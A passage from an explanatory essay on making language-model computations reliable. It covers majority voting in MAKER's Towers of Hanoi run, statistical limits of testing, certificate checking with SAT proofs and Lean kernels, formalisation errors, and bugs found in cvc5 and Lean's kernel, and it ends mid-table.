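Requiring a lead of several votes makes errors much rarer. Suppose the model is wrong 1% of the time, always with the same wrong answer. The odds against that answer on a single vote are 99 to 1, and each extra vote of lead multiplies them by 99. With a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The model that Meyerson and colleagues chose, GPT-4.1-mini, was wrong much less than 1% of the time, so a lead of three was enough, and MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

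Voting takes at least three model calls per step here, or more than three million in total. The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. At a 1% error rate, the winning answer needs a lead only one or two votes larger for a task a thousand times as long. But the steps have to stay small. If each call covers many moves, two samples seldom agree on all of them, and the expected number of calls rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

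This probably explains why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only marginally extended the length of the tasks the model could complete. They took the vote on the model's output for a whole turn, and once most attempts contain an error, few correct outputs are left to match each other.

People supplied MAKER's strategy, so its success is little evidence of whether a model could work out the steps itself. Meyerson and colleagues also accept that a conventional program could solve the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test how far a language model's reliability could extend.

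Voting's larger weakness is that it removes only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two runs of GPT-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than expected by chance. MAKER made this less common by discarding badly formatted or unusually long answers, because the model tended to produce such answers when its reasoning had gone wrong.

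One step still needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the model repeatedly treated disk 14, the first in its list, as the top one. It then moved disk 13 onto it, although disk 2 was on top. The correct answer eventually won, but if this misreading had been the more common answer, more votes would have made it more likely to win.

Even a small share of errors that repeated attempts have in common limits how much voting can help. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, and on a tenth of those nearly every attempt makes the same mistake. Voting can remove most of the other errors, but it leaves an error rate of 0.1%, which is enough to spoil most computations of 1,000 steps. GPT-5's misalignment errors may be of this kind, since they depend on the length of the numbers, which repeating the question doesn't change.

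Long before language models, software engineers found that programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, which limits how many bugs a vote among the programs can hide. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

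### What testing can establish

Whatever combination of reasoning and voting a system uses, someone still has to measure its error rate. Testing is the obvious method, but it becomes very slow as that rate approaches zero.

If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *N* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, and lower for any higher rate. *N* trials without an error therefore support only the claim that the rate is below about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's 60 correct sums of up to 100 digits are compatible with an error rate of up to 5% per sum. A million-step computation needs a rate of one in 100 million, and establishing that with the same confidence would take 300 million trials without an error.

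Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Such software often must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A tester running one copy would expect to wait about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

Fixing bugs as they turn up doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell with each bug removed, and found that reaching the required level would take about 340,000 years for the last bug alone. Voting among versions doesn't help either, because testers would first have to show that the versions almost never fail together, which takes just as long. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard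 IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability by statistical testing.

The 3/*N* bound applies equally to neural networks and SAT solvers because it treats a system as a black box. If a solver has passed a million tests and no one has proved anything about it, the tests establish only that its error rate is below three in a million. Advocates of external solvers can't establish by testing alone that a solver's error rate is near zero.

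Conventional programs have a practical advantage because their trials are quick to run. If a simple operation takes a microsecond, 300 million of them take five minutes. For a system like MAKER, 300 million steps would mean nearly 300 repeats of the whole puzzle and about a billion model calls. Conventional code can also be proved correct, and a proof can cover every input at once.

A network may also behave differently on computations longer than any it was tested on. Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests can rule this out when each step can read the steps before it, as in written reasoning. The proof constructs a network with a small disturbance that depends on the length of the text. For any finite set of tests, some version of this network passes them all and then fails on a longer run. Real models may not fail this way, but passing the tests doesn't rule it out.

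Sketchpad, the system that gives Mohsenvand's paper its name, avoids the problem by restricting the network's input. A small vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, receives three cells of a worksheet at a time and has no access to its earlier steps. The cells hold the carry, which is blank or 1, and two digits, each of which is blank or between 0 and 9, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible inputs. If the model gives the right output for all 242, every column of every sum will be right, because each correct step leads to another of these inputs.

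With multiplication, division and square roots included, there are 2,446 views, and the trained model gets every one right. It also solved all 220 problems in the comparison with the larger models, but the guarantee comes from checking every view, which is possible only because there are so few.

The check is valid only for the hardware and number format that Mohsenvand used. Compressing the weights of an earlier version to 4 bits turned some safe answers into wrong ones. The model also needs a conventional program to lay out the problem, choose the next three cells and write the results. Mohsenvand's proofs assume that this program follows the rules of long addition or division.

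## Checking an answer without trusting its source

Checking a single answer is often much easier than establishing how reliable its source is.

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) began a theory of how to check a program's answer without trusting the program. The checker receives the answer for one input and may also run the program on other inputs. It rejects a wrong answer with high probability, and it accepts with high probability if the program is right on every input.

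Casting out nines is a much older check of this kind. It replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeating this until one digit is left. For 27 + 33, the digit sums are 9 and 6, which add up to 15 and so reduce to 6. The right answer, 60, also reduces to 6, but a model that misses the carry gets 50, which reduces to 5.

The check never catches the misalignment errors that GPT-5 often made, because shifting a number sideways doesn't change its digits. The correct sum of 4,321 and 1,234 is 5,555, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 44,444. Both leave a remainder of 2 after division by 9. Division by 7 distinguishes them, leaving remainders of 4 and 1. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) proves that a prime divisor chosen at random from a large enough range exposes any wrong product with high probability.

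McConnell and colleagues want programs to return a certificate with every answer so that the answer is easier to check. Suppose someone wants to split a group of people into two teams so that no two rivals are on the same team. If this is possible, the certificate is the list of teams. If it is impossible, the certificate is a loop with an odd number of people, each a rival of the next, such as Ann, Bob and Cem. Teams have to alternate around the loop, so Ann would have to be on both. The user only needs to know that such a loop rules out a split, not that every impossible case contains one.

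Certificates are necessary because no checker can check a yes or no answer by itself in less time than it takes to solve the problem. If a checker could, anyone could solve the problem faster by submitting both answers and keeping the one the checker accepted.

Certificates also avoid some of the limits of testing. Ordinary tests need inputs whose right answers someone already knows, whereas a program that returns certificates is tested every time it runs.

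### Refuting four clauses

A SAT solver reads a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is a set of alternatives joined by "or", and a solution has to make at least one alternative in every clause true. Take these four:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Setting both variables to true satisfies the first three clauses. That assignment is its own certificate, because a checker needs only one pass through the clauses, even if there are millions, to confirm that each contains a true literal.

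Adding clause 4 removes the only solution. With two variables, a checker could confirm this by trying all four assignments, but with 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰. The certificate is therefore a list of further clauses ending with the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can't be true. Here the list needs only two lines.

| Line of the proof | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| 5. a | Assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, and clause 2 forces b to be false. This is a contradiction, so the checker adds clause 5. |
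| 6. (empty) | Starts from clause 5, which makes a true. Clause 3 then forces b to be true, and clause 4 forces b to be false. This is a contradiction, so the four clauses have no solution. |

The checker assumes the opposite of the new clause, then looks for clauses with only one alternative left and must make that alternative true. This process, called unit propagation, requires no guessing. The solver had the harder task of finding that "a" was a useful clause to derive.

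A faulty proof fails the same test. If a buggy solver submitted line 5 for a formula without clause 1, the checker would assume that a is false, and clause 2 would force b to be false, but no contradiction would follow. The checker would correctly reject the line, since making both variables false satisfies the other three clauses.

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) explains the widely used DRAT format, which works like this but allows two more kinds of step. A proof can delete clauses that are no longer needed, and it can add a clause that doesn't follow from the formula, as long as a formula that has solutions still has at least one afterward.

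For example, "a" doesn't follow from "a or b", because b alone could be true. But if no clause contains "not a", making a true can't make any clause false, so a proof may add "a" as a clause. If some clauses contain "not a", the checker combines each of them with the new clause, leaves out "not a", and uses unit propagation to confirm that the result follows from the formula. Solvers use such steps to exploit symmetry, among other things.

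### How large proofs get

Heule and colleagues used DRAT to settle the long-standing question of whether the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. They found that this is possible for *n* up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on.

Anyone can check in about a second that a division of the numbers 1 to 7,824 into two groups leaves no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) within either group. The proof that no such division exists for the numbers 1 to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes. It took about 35,000 hours of processor time to find and another 16,000 to check. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they split the problem into cases, but others have to spend about 13,000 processor hours regenerating the proof from that file before they can check it.

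The checker was an ordinary program, so it could contain bugs. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the work with a formally verified checker.

| Step | Processor days |
|---|---|
| Solving the problem again and writing a 175-terabyte proof | 508 |
| Translating it into a more detailed format (389 terabytes) | 871 |
| Checking it with the verified checker | 2,608 |

Here checking took five times as long as solving. It also did not confirm that the formula correctly encodes the mathematical question. Heule and colleagues' program for writing the formula has only 19 lines, so a person can read all of it.

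Most proofs are much smaller, and solver developers now produce them routinely. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a solver must print its solution whenever it reports that one exists. In the Main track it must also write a proof whenever it reports that none exists, and a single wrong answer or proof disqualifies it. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* lists the accepted proof checkers, along with formally verified programs that confirm their results.

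The tracks for parallel and cloud solvers don't require proofs of impossibility. These solvers run on many processors that exchange clauses, so one processor's proof may depend on steps that another took. In July, SAtRes (2026), a research group in Karlsruhe, presented a format that lets the processors write and check their parts of the proof in parallel.

### A small kernel

A verified checker is easier to build if proofs spell out every detail, but short proofs are easier for solvers to write. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that let solvers write short proofs while giving the verified checker detailed ones. VeriPB reads the solver's proof and translates it into a more restricted "kernel format". CakePB, which is formally verified, then checks the translation against the original formula. If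 VeriPB makes a mistake, CakePB should reject the result, so users don't have to trust VeriPB any more than they trust the solver.

Proof assistants apply the same design to mathematics in general. In Lean, a widely used one, people write proofs with the help of tactics, which are programs that carry out anything from a single step to a long automated search. Whatever the tactics do, they must produce a complete formal proof, which Lean's kernel checks against a fixed set of logical rules.

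De Moura (2026) gives a small example in *Lean*. A number *n* is odd if there is some *k* for which *n* = 2*k* + 1, so a proof that 3 is odd has to supply a suitable *k*. De Moura's faulty proof supplies 2. Lean rejects it because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, even though 3 is odd. Lean accepts the proof when *k* is 1.

Lean's tactics can be as complicated as their developers like, and can include a language model, because a kernel checks the proofs they produce. Kernels can have bugs too, but Lean has several independent ones, and a user can check the same proof with more than one.

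### The argument from Sudoku

Kong and colleagues argue for symbolic components on the grounds that checking an answer takes less computation than finding one. They chose Sudoku as their test problem because its rules are exact and a program can check a completed grid in under a microsecond. Researchers can also vary the difficulty by changing the number of given digits, without changing the rules.

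The survey's evidence comes mostly from earlier papers. SATNet, a network that learns the rules of Sudoku from examples, solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, the range it was trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. AKOrN, the best purely neural system in the survey, solved 89.5% of these harder puzzles, even when choosing among 4,096 attempts at each. NeurASP uses a network only to read images of the digits and leaves the solving to a symbolic solver. It satisfied the rules every time after 25 training examples, whereas a network that had to learn the rules needed 216,000.

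The comparison with NeurASP mainly shows that a program with the rules built in doesn't have to learn them. Kong and colleagues agree, and see this as the reason to use such a program. Their most recent figure for a general language model is GPT-5's 33% on a set of difficult Sudoku variants. It dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about current models.

In one proposed system, a network suggests an answer and a checker tests it. If the answer breaks a rule, the network receives a list of the violations and tries again. After a set number of failures, a conventional solver takes over. Every answer the user receives has come from the solver or passed the checker, so none breaks the stated rules, however unreliable the network is.

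This guarantee is sound, but Sudoku is a poor example of the network's usefulness. Kong and colleagues estimate that the network takes about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, and report that Tdoku, a conventional solver, takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest ones. Sending every puzzle straight to Tdoku would be more than 200 times faster. The network is useful only if the solver is slow or can't read the input.

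Kong and colleagues think the most serious objection is that larger models will eventually solve the problem. One of their replies is the theoretical claim that, for any computable function, a trained network must be wrong on some inputs. As stated, this is too strong, since Mohsenvand's small trained arithmetic model gave the right output for every possible input. Their economic reply is better. Even if a model rarely broke the rules, a check would cost almost nothing and would catch the remaining violations.

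They partly agree with critics who think ordinary tool use is enough. A model with tools can still answer without calling the solver, state the problem wrongly or ignore the result. A compulsory checker prevents the model from skipping the solver or ignoring its result, but it prevents a misstated problem only if the constraints come from somewhere other than the model.

A third objection is that real constraints are rarely as tidy as Sudoku's. Kong and colleagues reply that checking some of them is better than checking none. In drug discovery, for example, a program can enforce the rules of chemical bonding while a network estimates toxicity. They also reject using a second neural network as the checker, because it would sometimes accept wrong answers. A sound checker doesn't have this weakness, although a model may still make mistakes when translating the problem for it.

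### A checker or a solver?

If a certificate that is easy to check proves an answer is right, it doesn't matter where the answer came from, even if the source is a neural network. McConnell and colleagues make this point about software. A user doesn't need to see a program's source code, and can even accept a result from a program that someone has tampered with, provided the certificate passes.

As with the workshop schedule, certificates that are easy to check therefore justify an external checker but not necessarily an external solver. This limits the whole case for solvers. Some of Kong and colleagues' evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports their title. On a delivery-routing problem with time windows, one neural method produced routes that broke the constraints 38.22% of the time. A newer method that repeatedly refines its routes reduced this to 0.03%. In theorem proving,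 a model that had the Lean kernel check its steps solved 95.08% of a standard test set. In both cases, learned systems supplied the answers and the results depended on a reliable check.

A checker can make a system sound, but it can't make the system complete. If a network is right 90% of the time, adding a checker gives the user a right answer 90% of the time and no answer otherwise. Trying again may help, but if the problem has no solution, the network could keep failing forever without showing that none exists. A complete solver would eventually find a solution or prove that there is none.

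A language model can also suggest extra constraints to narrow a solver's search, as Szeider describes. For one scheduling puzzle, a model suggested fixing everyone's group in the second week, and the solver then took three minutes on cases it had failed to solve in ten hours. Such a constraint may rule out valid solutions, so if the solver finds none, the original problem may still have one. Any solution it does find also satisfies the original constraints. Szeider's system runs the original problem alongside the narrowed one, so a bad suggestion wastes some computing time but can't produce a wrong answer.

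A solver is hardest to replace for refutations, because something has to produce the proof. At about four characters per token, a 200-terabyte proof is about 50 trillion tokens long. Percepta's transformer, at 30,000 tokens per second, would take more than 50 years to write it out, while the conventional solver needed about a year and a half of processor time to regenerate it. A network might find a much shorter proof, though, and Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable one exists.

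The distinction between checking and solving hardly matters for simple arithmetic. A conventional program can redo an addition about as quickly as it can check one, so the natural checker is a calculator, which is also a solver.

### When no cheap certificate exists

A checker alone is not enough when there is no certificate, or when the certificate is too large or takes too long to check. Claims that an answer is the best possible often have this problem, although some are easy to prove.

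Suppose a workshop wants to maximise 3*x* + 2*y*, where *x* and *y* can't be negative, *x* + *y* is at most 4 and *x* is at most 3. Choosing *x* = 3 and *y* = 1 gives 11. Doubling *x* + *y* ≤ 4 gives 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8, and adding *x* ≤ 3 gives 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11, so no choice can give more than 11. The certificate consists of the multipliers for the two limits, 2 and 1. Problems of this type are called linear programs, and every one that has a best solution has such a certificate.

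Problems with yes-or-no choices, such as tours and timetables, generally don't have such short proofs. In Szeider's tour of Austria, the solver's only confirmation that no shorter route exists was the entry "optimal: True", which proves nothing to a user who doesn't trust the solver. A second program could check this by trying all 20,160 possible tours of the nine cities, but 50 cities would have too many tours to try.

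The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) shows how often proofs of optimality succeed in practice. Its problems consist of inequalities over yes-or-no variables. In the optimisation track, solvers had an hour for each of 585 problems and could write proofs of up to 100 gigabytes, while the checker had five hours. A problem counted as solved if the solver reported either a best solution or that no solution existed.

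| Solver | Solved without writing proofs | Solved while writing proofs | Confirmed by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-PB (winner) | 369 | – | – |
| RoundingSat | 321 | 318 | 317 |
| Exact | 311 | 297 | 262 |

RoundingSat solved only three fewer problems when it had to write proofs, and the checker confirmed all but one of the answers it gave. Exact's total dropped by more, and the checker did not confirm 35 of its answers. The winner solved 52 more problems than any solver did with confirmed proofs, so a user who insists on confirmed proofs currently has to give up some answers. The organisers advise caution about some results because they couldn't check every claim.

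Proving that no plan exists can be even harder. For example, a SAT solver can show that no plan of up to 50 steps works, but a plan of 51 steps might. Ruling out plans of every length can mean accounting for every situation the actions could lead to, and 100 yes-or-no facts allow more than 10³⁰ situations. Kong and colleagues concede that exact checking may not be quick for problems this hard. They suggest looking for quick ways to expose wrong answers and checking whatever parts can be checked.

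Numerical results have a different problem, because computers round most numbers. Sometimes an easy check can bound the error. McConnell and colleagues estimate the square root of 2.5 as 1.58. Its square is 2.4964, which is 0.0036 too low, and a short calculation shows that the estimate is within 0.0015 of the true root. But a long simulation seldom has an equation that its final result must satisfy. A checker might have to repeat the simulation while tracking the rounding error at every step, which would take more work than the original computation.

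In such cases, users have to trust the solver or rely on a proof that it is correct. Proving a solver correct is usually much harder than proving a checker correct. McConnell and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the proof also has to cover the compiler, the operating system and the processor. They also show that such a proof can serve as a certificate if the program returns its code and the proof with each answer.

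The case for a solver over a trained network is strongest here. Engineers have methods for proving things about code with explicit rules, whereas exhaustive tests like Mohsenvand's work only for a trained model with very few possible inputs. But a compiled transformer also follows explicit rules, and Turkcan has proved part of one correct. So the need for a proof is a reason to use a program whose rules people can analyse, whether it runs inside or outside the network.

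## How answers from external solvers can still be wrong

A proof that passes a checker confirms the answer to the formal problem the solver received. But the user asked a question in ordinary language, and several steps between that question and the reply can go wrong.

### One question through the chain

Suppose the workshop's manager asks a language model whether the workshop could finish its three jobs in seven hours instead of eight. The correct answer is no, because machine 1 has seven hours of work and the last job to leave it still needs time on machine 2.

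The model first has to formalise the question as constraints that describe this workshop. It then has to send them to the solver instead of answering from its own reasoning. The solver has to report that no schedule exists, and if it makes a mistake, a checker has to reject its proof. Finally, the model has to pass the result on unchanged.

Let F stand for a correct formalisation, C for a call to the solver, S for a correct result from solving and checking, and R for a correct reply. The chance that everything goes right is

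P(F) × P(C given F) × P(S given F and C) × P(R given F, C and S).

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds if all earlier steps have succeeded, so the formula holds even if the errors are related. No factor can exceed 1, so the product can't exceed its smallest factor. If a model formalises 95% of questions correctly, the whole chain works at most 95% of the time, however exact the solver is. The numbers in this table are invented, but they show where an improvement would help.

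| Step | Starting point | Perfect solver | Better formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalisation | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Calling the solver | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Solving and checking | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Copying the result | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Everything goes right | 93.9% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

A wrong formalisation can give the right answer by luck, especially when the answer is yes or no. If the model omits the constraint that machine 2 handles one job at a time, the solver still finds that seven hours are too few, because the argument about machine 1 doesn't depend on that constraint. If the model instead omits the same constraint for machine 1, the solver returns a seven-hour schedule in which all three jobs start on machine 1 at hour 0.

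The mistake about machine 2 might change the answer only when the task lengths or time limit change. Suppose each job's second task took three hours and the limit were ten. The faulty constraints would allow a schedule, even though machine 2 would have nine hours of work and couldn't start before hour 2, so it would finish at hour 11 at the earliest. Because faulty constraints can still give the right answer to some problems, tests that count right yes-or-no answers can overstate how often a model formalises correctly.

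A model working without a solver can also misread the question, so not every formalisation error is a disadvantage of using a solver. Suppose that in the starting case, three of the five percentage points come from misreading the question and two from mistakes in the formal language. A model working alone would misread the same 3%, and would match the solver's 93.9% if it computed correctly on about 97% of the rest. Current models exceed that 97% on short calculations, but in Mohsenvand's test even the best models fell slightly below it on sums of 1,000 digits. With these numbers, the solver improves accuracy only when the computation is long or difficult.

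### The same verdict for different problems

Formalisation errors are hard to notice because the solver works correctly on whatever it receives. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes "less than" where the question required "greater than". Both versions have solutions, so the solver reports "satisfiable" for each, and a test that compares only the verdicts won't detect the error.

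A solver can compare two formalisations more thoroughly by looking for a case that one allows and the other forbids. If no such case exists, the two are logically equivalent. With an eight-hour limit, this check would expose the missing constraint on machine 2, because the faulty version allows schedules in which two jobs overlap there. It would miss the error with a seven-hour limit, because neither version allows any schedule.

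This comparison needs a correct formalisation, which a user normally doesn't have. The user has only the original question, and no program can test a formalisation against that in the same way because, as *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) explains, ordinary language has no formal definition.

One way around the problem is to translate the constraints back into ordinary language. *Symbolic Informalization* develops fixed rules that turn formal statements into fluent text in several languages. A user who can't read constraints might then notice that a sentence about machine 2 is missing. But the user has to read carefully, and missing conditions are harder to spot than wrong ones.

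*Beyond Solver Verdicts* trains a model to do the comparison instead. Its training examples are labelled right or wrong according to whether they are logically equivalent to a reference formalisation. The trained model scores a new formalisation from the question and the constraints alone, and it correctly distinguished the two versions in the reversed-sign example. The labels are only as good as the references, and the paper doesn't assume that a reference fully captures what the person asking meant.

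Kong and colleagues would object to a learned model in this role, because soundness would then be only probable. They have no such objection to a model that translates questions for a solver or kernel, because a sound program still decides what to accept.

That reply is correct for the formal constraints, but not for the user's question. If a model writes the constraints and no sound program can check the translation, then by Kong and colleagues' own reasoning the whole system is reliable only with some probability. The exception is when people write the constraints. An organisation that applies the same rules to thousands of cases can have experts check the formal rules once. The model then translates only the facts of each case, which gives it fewer chances to make mistakes.

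### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematics provides some of the best-documented cases, because researchers publish both the written theorem and its formal version. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. But the formal statement is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

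Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false, so no one can prove it unless the kernel has a bug. The misformalisation therefore does little harm beyond wasted effort. A misformalisation is more dangerous when it turns a hard question into a true statement that is easy to prove.

*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) includes a deliberately flawed formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The flawed version requires only that subtracting the target from the sum of two primes gives 0. Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so a subtraction that would go below zero also gives 0. For a target of 20, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the formal statement even though they add up to 6, because Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0.

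The pair 3 and 3 therefore satisfies the formal statement for every even number from 6 up, and the proof is trivial. A public checking service ran six kernel checks on the proof, and all six accepted it. Karazoupis then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers and found that it was the wrong answer for all of them except 6. The kernels correctly confirmed a true statement, but that statement has almost nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

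Karazoupis made this mistake deliberately, so it doesn't show how often models make such mistakes by accident. A reader who tried a single example would have noticed the error. Trying a few concrete values is an easy way to test any formalisation, but less useful when the objects are too abstract to compute with.

Formal code can also fail to state the theorem it is meant to verify. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena reports that of 290 theorems with such code, around 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem corresponds to a corollary in the paper.

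A reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "the main result has passed a checker" would have been wrong about 13% of the time. That figure isn't a rate of translation errors. OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems, and in some cases it probably hadn't finished the formalisation.

An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of code. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's main mathematics library. Axiom Math's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, in a collection of more than 250,000 AI-written lines. The Xena post says its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

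According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom proved it. This makes sense for a classification, which lists every object of a certain kind. If the code defined one of the listed groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning does not apply to Karazoupis's statement, which is easier to prove than the real conjecture.

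Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that even when the formal theorem is right, its Lean proof may not follow the written argument. A model that has to produce a proof that Lean accepts can change the argument wherever the written one doesn't work. They report that, for this reason, OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written one.

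If the formal statement is right, a checked proof establishes the theorem, whatever argument the paper contains. A mismatch between the proof and the paper's argument still matters to readers who want to learn from that argument or reuse part of it, because no one has checked it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No method can therefore always work, but the proof gives no estimate of how often translation fails on ordinary questions, most of which are much less ambiguous than the worst case.

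### Fewer wrong answers or fewer questions left open

A system can reduce formalisation errors by translating each question more than once and answering only if the translations are equivalent. Suppose each translation is right 95% of the time. The table shows the worst case, in which all wrong translations of a question are equivalent.

| Rule | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Wrong answers if 2% of questions mislead every attempt |
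|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept one translation | 95% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Two must agree | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 2.1% |
| Three must agree | 85.7% | 0.01% | 14.3% | 2.0% |

If the errors are independent, a second translation cuts wrong answers by a factor of 20. But it also leaves nearly one question in ten unanswered, and a single translation would have got half of those right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer would be. For a bank checking loans against its lending rules, sending 10% of cases to a person may be much cheaper than approving the wrong loans.

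The last column shows the limit of this method. Suppose 2% of questions contain a phrase the model always misinterprets, such as "next Friday" or "up to ten". Every translation of those questions then contains the same mistake, and the agreement between translations makes a wrong answer look reliable. Adding a third or a tenth translation hardly helps. Using different models may help more, as long as they don't make the same mistake.

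A learned judge like the one in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* requires the same choice, because it scores each formalisation and someone has to set the minimum score to accept. A stricter threshold lets fewer wrong formalisations through but rejects more correct ones. A reported rate of wrong acceptances therefore means little without the share of questions that the system refused to answer.

If two translations differ, a solver can also find a concrete case that only one of them allows, and the system can ask the user whether that case is acceptable. The workshop's manager may never have thought to say that machine 2 handles one job at a time, but would immediately see the problem with a schedule that puts two jobs on it at once. Asking takes the manager's time, but it turns some of the unanswered cases into right answers.

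### Calling the solver and copying its answer

In the addition test by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script when it could run code. It still gave some wrong sums, either because it hadn't used the Python interpreter or because it had miscopied the interpreter's correct result.

These errors are very unlikely to come from formalisation, since few problems are easier to formalise than adding two given numbers. The grading can't explain them either, because a model would still have passed if it had printed the right number and then a wrong one.

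A language model copies a 100-digit number token by token, just as it would write the number out if it were calculating it. If the chance of miscopying a digit is one in 10,000, a 100-digit result will be wrong about 1% of the time and a 1,000-digit result nearly 10% of the time. Other errors in long computations accumulate by the same formula, but copying should have a lower error rate per digit because it is easier than adding.

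The software that runs the solver can prevent copying errors by inserting the result directly into the reply, so the model never has to retype it. This is easy for a number or a timetable, but harder when the model has to explain the result in words, because it may still write that a schedule exists when the solver reported that none does.

Software can also determine when to call the solver, as Chen's router did. A fixed rule works well when the software can identify the type of question. But when only one sentence in a long conversation needs exact computation, the model still has to identify that sentence.

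Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and newer ones probably fail less often to call a tool when they should. But as a model gets better at arithmetic without a tool, it may also call one less often. Skipping the tool would be harmless on questions the model nearly always gets right, but more of a problem on slightly longer ones, where it gives wrong answers without any sign of difficulty.

### A wrong "unsatisfiable"

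Solvers themselves have bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one in cvc5, a leading SMT solver. TBTL develops NAVe, a tool that verifies programs for zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let people prove something, such as their age, without revealing the underlying data. Some cryptocurrency systems use these proofs to protect large sums of money.

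NAVe turns a program into equations and uses cvc5 to check whether any values would break the program's rules. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no such values exist, so NAVe reports that the program is safe. During testing, TBTL's engineers noticed that cvc5 sometimes reported "unsatisfiable" for equations that did have a solution.

They reduced the failure to a five-line example that asks for values satisfying 2*x* + *y* = 4. The solver reported that there was no solution, but *x* = 0 and *y* = 4 is one.

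The expression 2*x* + *y* looks like a two-digit binary number. If *x* and *y* were binary digits, each would be 0 or 1, and the total could be at most 3. The solver applied this limit without first checking that *x* and *y* were binary digits, because the check came a few lines later in the code. TBTL fixed the bug by moving six lines, and the developers added the fix to cvc5 on 27 February 2026.

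This kind of wrong answer is especially dangerous in verification. In this case, it would have marked an unsafe program as safe. An "unsatisfiable" answer on its own includes no proof to check, but a certificate would have exposed the error.

Several verification tools for zero-knowledge programs rely on cvc5. At least two, NAVe and the open-source version of Picus, use the part that contained the bug. The same bug might therefore have caused both tools to give wrong results on the same program.

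cvc5 had a strong record in competitions, yet this bug affected an equation that a schoolchild could solve. The assumption that a solver's error rate is near zero therefore needs support from certificates or proofs, although one bug is not enough to estimate how often solvers give wrong answers.

### Bugs in proof checkers

A checker is simpler than a solver, but it can have bugs too. The bug that attracted the most attention in 2026 concerned the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. No one has found an exception.

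On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same method could also have proved the conjecture, and the "disproof" was not evidence either way.

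Lean's underlying logic was sound, but the kernel, the program that implemented it, failed to check one part of certain definitions. Developers submitted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

More fixes followed. Lean's release notes list nine actual or possible soundness bugs that its developers corrected within a month.

| Release | Soundness bugs fixed | Found by | Effect on separate checking |
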